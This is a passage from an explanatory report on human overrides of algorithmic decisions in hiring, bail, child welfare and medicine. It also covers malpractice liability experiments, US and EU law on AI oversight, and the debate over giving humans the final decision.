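Employers seldom assign applicants to managers at random, so researchers need other comparisons. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service jobs, where the median worker stayed 99 days. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could hire anyone. The researchers counted an exception when a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired.

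They compared 445 managers, mostly with others at the same location who had similar applicants. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, with job tenure 6% to 7% shorter for a one-standard-deviation increase in a manager's exception rate. The test also helped less where managers often ignored it. The researchers estimate that introducing it lengthened tenure by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but only about 9% at locations one standard deviation above that.

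These comparisons are between managers, so they don't show that every exception was a mistake. A manager who made only a few well-chosen exceptions could still outperform the test, much as the loan officers who noticed contradictions outperformed their algorithm.

Hoffman and colleagues came closer to judging individual exceptions by following applicants whom a manager passed over one month but the firm hired later. Greens who had been passed over for a red stayed about 14% longer than the red, and yellows about 12% longer. Greens who had been passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer than the yellow, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This method recovers some of the missing outcomes, but only for people who were still available and whom the firm eventually wanted to hire.

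The firms' data also don't include job offers. If a green applicant turned down an offer and the manager then hired a yellow applicant, the records would wrongly show an exception. The main result held when the researchers looked only at months with at least as many green applicants as hires, when this was less likely.

### Randomizing whether the judge sees the score

An institution can avoid many of these difficulties by showing the algorithm's advice in a random selection of cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), describes it as apparently the first randomized trial of risk scores in real court decisions. Judges chose between requiring cash bail and releasing people on a signature,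 without a deposit. In 948 of the 1,891 cases in the data, chosen at random, the judges saw risk scores and a recommendation.

Random assignment lets us compare judges with and without the score, even though it doesn't reveal how anyone on cash bail would have behaved without it. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, and the same unknown number, *N*, in each would behave well if released on a signature. Requiring cash bail from any of these people is an error. If 640 people in the group without scores are released on a signature and behave well, the judges made *N* − 640 such errors. If 660 do in the group with scores, the judges made *N* − 660. The scores therefore prevented 20 errors, whatever *N* is. The records already show the other kind of error, releasing someone who then commits misconduct.

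This comparison works only if the scores affect defendants' behaviour through the judge's decision and in no other way. It would fail if a judge told defendants that a computer had rated them dangerous and this changed how they behaved.

Judges' decisions differed from the algorithm's recommendation in 30% of cases when they did not see it and in 24% when they did. Their overall error rate did not change. Nobody in the trial followed the algorithm automatically, so the researchers could calculate only a range for how well it would have done alone. Even so, they found it would have made significantly more errors than the judges in predicting missed court dates and new violent crimes. A large language model deciding alone also did worse than the judges. All these results come from interim data, which the researchers used to illustrate their method.

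Angelova and colleagues, by contrast, found that an algorithm beat most judges, but they made the algorithm release as many people as each judge did. The Wisconsin algorithm was harsher than the judges. It recommended cash bail for about 37% of the defendants in the group without scores, while the judges required it from 25%, and most of the algorithm's extra errors came from this difference. An algorithm can be good at ranking defendants by risk and still recommend bail for too many of them. A court using such an algorithm should lower the number of bail recommendations before deciding whether its judges override too often.

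### Child-welfare workers who saw the wrong score

A software fault gave researchers another way to study overrides. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers who answer a child-welfare hotline decide which reports to investigate. A program gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home is high enough, a worker who decides against investigating needs a supervisor's approval. For a time, the program miscalculated some of its inputs and displayed scores that were too high or too low.

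De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the correct scores and examined 11,802 reports from before and after the program's introduction. Workers investigated 66% of the reports that the program displayed as requiring investigation, and 57% of those whose correct score would not have required it. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest.

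The comparison uses the correctly calculated score as the standard, so it doesn't depend on knowing what happened to children whose cases nobody investigated. The investigations provided a further check. Among investigated families with displayed scores in the same range, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

The study is good evidence that people can catch faulty inputs, but weaker evidence about whether they can improve on a program that works properly. The workers could look up the correct records, so they could often check whether a score was wrong, just as someone could check for the hip cast in Meehl's example. They had also learned the job before the program existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether newer workers, who have always had a score on the screen, would notice as much.

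### Testing whether experts know something extra

A hospital may want to know whether its doctors have useful information that its algorithm lacks, even if the algorithm is more accurate overall. Alur, Laine and colleagues devised a test for this in *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) and applied it to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the gut, whom doctors either admitted or sent home. A standard score estimates these patients' risk from nine facts, such as blood pressure and pulse.

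The test pairs patients who are identical on all nine facts. Suppose doctors admitted one patient in a pair and sent the other home, and only one of the two turned out to need hospital care. If the doctors knew nothing useful beyond the nine facts, they would have admitted the right patient about half the time. Swapping the two decisions would then be as likely to remove errors as to add them. A computer makes such swaps at random many times and counts how often the total number of errors is as low as the doctors' actual total.

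Among 1,000 identical pairs, swapping the decisions would have added errors in 42, removed them in 2, and made no difference in the rest. If the doctors had no extra information, the chance of a result this lopsided would be below one in a thousand. Yet their decisions were right only 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and caught nearly as many of the patients who needed care. Doctors can know things an algorithm doesn't and still do worse than it does, which is consistent with Grove and Meehl's arithmetic.

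Missing outcomes are less of a problem here than in court, because the hospitals recorded whether patients came back within 30 days. But an admitted patient may receive a procedure that a similar patient sent home would have managed without, and the study would count that admission as correct. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their test ignores the effect of decisions on outcomes. The test also needs closely matched pairs, which are hard to find when an algorithm uses hundreds of facts or a whole scan. And it doesn't identify what the doctors know. If they know which patients take blood thinners, and the score leaves this out, the hospital might do better to add it to the score than to encourage overrides.

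Other medical evidence is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Abaluck and colleagues, which found that most departures from guidelines for an irregular heartbeat were not justified by measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment. They also cite Finkelstein and colleagues, who found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other people do, perhaps because they know more.

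An expert may know something the algorithm doesn't and still not improve any decision. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, raise this objection to tests like the one by Alur and colleagues. Suppose an algorithm gives a patient a 30% chance of disease, and a clinician's independent negative judgement lowers it to about 10%. If a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, treatment is warranted above a 5% risk, so the patient gets treated either way. If a miss is only 4 times as harmful, the threshold is 20%, and the clinician's judgement spares the patient treatment. At a 10% risk, treating has an expected harm of 0.9 false alarms and not treating has an expected harm of 0.4, so the judgement reduces expected harm by 0.5 false alarms.

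Shah and colleagues proved that the value of consulting an expert equals the average of such gains over everything the expert might say. They then estimated this value for five radiologists reading 500 chest X-rays for five conditions, or 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. When misses and false alarms were equally harmful, readings that added more information tended to improve decisions more in all 25 combinations. When a false alarm was five times as harmful as a miss, the readings had no estimated value for decisions in 18 of the 25. Even among the tenth of X-rays on which the radiologist and the program disagreed most, about 97% of readings had no estimated value.

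The exact figures are uncertain because the researchers used the majority view of the other four radiologists as the truth and estimated how each reading should change the program's probability. Even so, a hospital with few radiologists to spare should send them the cases in which their opinion could change the treatment, which are not always the cases they know most about.

### Aims that the outcome leaves out

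A judge might release a risky defendant because jail would leave a sick child without a carer. If the defendant then misses a court date, the override will look like a mistake in the records, although the judge may have knowingly accepted that risk. An expert may also override an algorithm to treat groups more fairly. Researchers who score only one outcome could mistake mercy or fairness for poor judgement.

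The strength of this objection depends on what the expert may legally consider. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, bail judges may consider only the risk of misconduct. The researchers warn that the same comparison would be hard to interpret for sentencing, where judges may pursue several aims at once.

They also tested whether judges' other aims could explain the results. Judges might care more about violence than about missed court dates, so the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society. With these weights, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm, almost the same share as before. The researchers also repeated the analysis separately by defendants' race, age, education and type of charge. In each group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy also tended to produce smaller racial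 gaps in release between defendants with the same risk of misconduct, so the weaker judges don't seem to have sacrificed accuracy for racial fairness.

Ben-Michael and colleagues let the relative harm of the two errors vary, so a court that considers needless cash bail especially harmful can compare judges and algorithms on that basis. In hiring, a manager might knowingly pick someone who will leave early but work faster. Hoffman and colleagues had data on output per hour for about a quarter of the workers and found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people. In a trial in a city inspections department, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2022) similarly found that inspectors' overrides did not serve the department's other objectives (*Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*).

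Overrides can also make decisions less fair. Albright found that when Kentucky judges received recommendations for lenient bail, the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores grew, because some judges followed the recommendations more than others. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that asking judges to re-examine uncertain predictions could give biased judges more chances to override favourable ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no such growth in the racial gap in Allegheny County, where investigation rates for high-risk reports rose for both Black and white children.

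All these checks cover only aims that somebody has measured. If a judge makes an exception for one parent with a sick child, no comparison of large groups will detect it. A court could ask judges who override the algorithm to record whether they know a fact it lacks, disagree with its risk estimate, or accept the risk for another reason. The court could then compare the first two kinds of override with outcomes, and have a colleague review whether the reasons given for the third were true and applied equally to everyone.

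## How law and liability affect which side prevails

Arbitrators in the London breast screening study were nearly always right when they overruled the program, but only the women whose cancer they missed could sue. A doctor deciding whether to ignore an algorithm's flag therefore faces a personal risk of being sued, which the earlier calculations left out.

If treatment is worthwhile only above a 5% chance of disease, a doctor who fears a lawsuit for ignoring an algorithm's flag will also treat some flagged patients whose chance is lower. The doctor in effect adds a personal penalty, *L*, to the harm of a miss, *M*. If *F* is the harm of a false alarm, the threshold for treatment falls from *F*/(*F* + *M*) to *F*/(*F* + *M* + *L*). With a false alarm counted as 1 unit of harm, a miss as 19 and the penalty as 20, the threshold falls from 5% to 2.5%. Suppose 1,000 flagged patients each have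 a 3% chance of disease. Treating them all causes 970 false alarms and prevents 30 misses, which are only as harmful as 570 false alarms. The doctor expects the penalty only for ignoring a flag, and so may leave an unflagged patient with a 4% chance untreated.

The doctor may also give too little weight to the harm from false alarms, because most of it falls on others. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the radiology researcher Grayson Baird points out that patients go through the extra tests and everyone pays for them.

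This pressure could sometimes improve decisions. Clinicians in the kidney trial rejected about half of the model's correct suggestions, and fear of a lawsuit might have made them accept more. But it would also have made them accept more wrong ones.

Many radiologists worry about lawsuits. In a survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, over 52% of breast imaging specialists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. Some hospitals permanently store the AI's findings with the images, so a patient's lawyer may be able to show years later that a radiologist ignored a finding the AI had flagged.

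### What mock jurors punish

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes experiments in which members of the public judged invented malpractice cases. Michael Bernstein, Baird and colleagues published the first of these in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Their 1,334 participants, all US adults, read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. According to 2 Minute Medicine, they answered a single question, whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient, and a "no" meant siding with the patient.

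Each participant read one of five versions of the case. The table shows the share who sided with the patient, as reported in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| It missed the abnormality too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
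| It flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| It flagged it, and 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist missed the same abnormality in every version, but the share of participants who sided with the patient rose by 17 percentage points for the brain bleed and 14 for the cancer when the AI had flagged it. When the AI had missed it too, participants sided with the patient about as often as when no AI was used, so agreeing with a wrong AI gave the radiologist no clear protection.

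Telling participants that half of the AI's flags were wrong removed the penalty in the brain-bleed case. In the cancer case, it lowered the share siding with the patient by only about 6 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance because roughly 136 people read each version. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that people often assume AI "is magic and gets everything perfect", and become more sympathetic to radiologists when they learn that it makes mistakes.

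That explanation fits the 50% error rate better than the 1% rate. Participants who read that only 1% of the AI's all-clears were wrong learned that it was very reliable, yet were more lenient towards a radiologist who had missed the same bleed as the AI. They may have concluded that a bleed this AI missed was hard to see.

A jury would learn more from the algorithm's error rate in disagreements than from its error rate across all flags. In the running example, half of all flags are wrong, but 80% are wrong when the clinician has cleared the patient. A hospital with records of past disagreements could give a court that figure. The figure would not settle whether the radiologist was careful, because a 20% chance of a brain bleed may well justify another look.

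*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a later study by the same group, tested whether the radiologist's procedure matters. The 282 participants read about a radiologist who rejected an AI's correct flag of a brain bleed. If the radiologist had read the scan once, with the flag already visible, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% if the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with the flag. The second figure is close to the 56.3% in the earlier experiment's version without AI.

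The second reading therefore seems to remove most of the penalty for disagreeing with the AI, although it did not help the patient. It is unclear whether participants cared about the number of readings or about the radiologist forming an opinion before seeing the flag.

A second reading takes extra time, though, and people who answer before seeing the AI's advice seem to reject correct advice more often. A hospital could therefore adopt a procedure that protects its radiologists in court but leads them to miss more disease.

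### Following and rejecting treatment advice

Legal scholars had worried that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice, because the law favours standard care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this concern in 2020 with a representative sample of US adults. Participants read about a doctor treating ovarian cancer in a hospital where an AI routinely suggested chemotherapy doses. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment always harmed the patient. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

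Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026) repeated the experiment with US and German adults in 2023 and with German physicians in 2023 and 2024. They included physicians because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide malpractice cases.

| Dose the doctor gave | Had the AI recommended it? | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
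|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | No | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Five times larger | Yes | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Five times larger | No | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

In the 2020 study, participants rated either dose 1.22 points more reasonable when the AI had recommended it, but rated the standard dose only 0.68 points more reasonable than the larger one. They therefore thought it more reasonable to follow the AI's advice to give five times the normal dose than to reject that advice and give the normal dose. Because the treatment always caused harm, doctors who accepted the advice had followed bad advice, and those who rejected it had turned down good advice. Participants were thus more forgiving of over-reliance on the AI than of under-reliance.

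Tobia and colleagues predicted that the legal incentive to follow AI would grow as its use spread. The repeat experiment gives no sign of this. In 2023, the AI's backing raised US adults' ratings by only 0.42 points, about a third as much as before. When the AI recommended the larger dose, the ratings for accepting and rejecting its advice no longer differed significantly. The second survey worded its question differently, which may explain part of the drop. Tacconelli and colleagues still consider the result a replication, because the AI's backing and standard care each raised the ratings again.

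The German physicians rated accepting the larger dose as highly as accepting the standard one. This suggests that a system run by experts would not punish doctors for following unusual AI advice either. But the 248 physicians came from four university hospitals and may have less experience of giving evidence than court-appointed experts.

### From mock verdicts to real lawsuits

These experiments all begin after a patient has been harmed, but a doctor's legal risk also depends on how likely harm is. Suppose that following an AI's advice would harm 10% of similar patients and overriding it would harm 4%. Suppose also that every harmed patient sues, and jurors find against 40% of doctors who followed the advice and 75% of those who overrode it. The doctor would then lose lawsuits from 4% of all such patients by following the advice and from 3% by overriding it. As Tobia and colleagues note,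 a doctor who is confident enough that the advice is wrong should override it despite the jurors' bias.

Participants also decided alone after reading a short summary. In a real trial, jurors hear experts from both sides, examine the evidence, which may include the scan, and argue with each other. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who wrote that once someone points out an abnormality, even lay jurors can see it and find it hard to excuse a radiologist who didn't. If Berlin is right, a jury might blame the radiologist heavily with or without an AI flag, and the flag would matter less than in the experiments.

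Most malpractice claims end without a jury verdict against the doctor. *Diagnostic errors drive 83% of this specialty’s malpractice claims* (Becker's ASC) reports that 44.5% of cases against radiologists ended in a settlement, 27.2% in a verdict for the radiologist and 14.5% in dismissal. Mock verdicts are relevant to settlements because both sides negotiate with a likely verdict in mind. But mock verdicts can't show how often patients sue, how much money patients receive, or whether doctors change their decisions for fear of being sued.

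### Where US malpractice law stands

A patient who sues a doctor in the US must prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. Courts traditionally compared the doctor's conduct with what other doctors customarily do, and some now ask what a reasonable doctor would have done. Neither test includes a rule for when a doctor should follow an algorithm, and Bettelheim reports that there are few precedents.

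Customary medical practice may change as AI improves. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* suggests that failing to use a very accurate AI could one day count as a breach of duty, and that a doctor who overrides such an AI could face significant liability if the patient is harmed. It also warns experienced doctors against following AI blindly, and calls on medical societies to write guidelines on when overriding it is justified. A doctor could cite such guidelines in court as evidence of what the profession considers reasonable.

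Software companies can avoid liability through licensing agreements that leave final medical decisions to doctors. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama in which the developer of a tool that screened for heart abnormalities avoided liability this way.

In November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants laws that require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organization to be responsible for harmful errors. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce,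 2026) reports that the AMA's liability framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, which are contract terms that make one party cover another's legal losses.

These proposals would mainly help doctors who follow wrong advice. It is less clear that they would help a doctor who rejects correct advice, because the product did not cause the injury. Yet mock jurors judged that doctor most harshly. A law that protected only doctors who accept advice would give doctors another reason to follow the AI's advice when they disagree with it.

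### Human oversight in the EU

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and their human oversight directly, rather than relying on patients to sue. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation.

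These duties do not apply yet, because the EU postponed them in the summer of 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems in eight listed categories and August 2028 for other high-risk systems. The second group is AI built into products that the EU already regulates, which probably includes much diagnostic software. The postponement did not change the oversight duties. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the reform was mostly cosmetic and only bought the EU time.

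Article 14 warns about relying on AI too much but not about relying on it too little. A radiologist could comply with it while rejecting most of a program's correct alerts. Awareness of the risk may not prevent much over-reliance either, since flawed advice misled even the physicians in Pakistan, whose training had covered how to question it.

### Whether a human should have the last word

People who want a human to make the final decision first cite accountability. A patient can ask a doctor to explain a decision, and a court can hold the doctor responsible for it. They also want decisions to be contestable, meaning that the person affected can object and get a fair hearing, which a program can't provide if it can't take in new facts. The American Medical Association takes this side. Its chief executive, John Whyte, says in Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under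 physician oversight* (2026) that AI "cannot replace physician judgment".

Critics answer that giving a person the final decision can leave them with the blame but no real control. Bettelheim quotes Johns Hopkins researchers who wrote in *JAMA Health Forum* that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" because people think the operator controls the technology. They found that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

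The AMA's own examples support the critics. An AI may recommend a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the doctor making the final decision may be unable to judge the advice because they can't check what information the AI used. Legal and medical experts also worry that a program could misjudge how urgent a case is without the attending doctor knowing there was a decision to review.

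Radiologists disagree about who should be legally responsible for harmful AI outcomes. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take responsibility, and another 41% wanted radiologists and manufacturers to share it.

Part of the dispute disappears if others can share responsibility with the person who makes the decision. A pilot who obeys a bad TCAS order can cite the rule that requires obedience, and aviation regulators must then defend that rule. A hospital could also accept responsibility for a program it allows to decide some cases alone.

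Contestability doesn't always require a person to make the initial decision. A bank, for example, can reconsider a loan application that a program rejected. The case for human judgement beforehand is stronger when a mistake is irreversible, such as one that causes brain damage, provided the person has enough time and information to catch it. If a hospital gives its doctors only a few seconds to approve each output, or doesn't show them what information the program used, it would be fairer to hold the hospital responsible for the errors they miss than the doctors.
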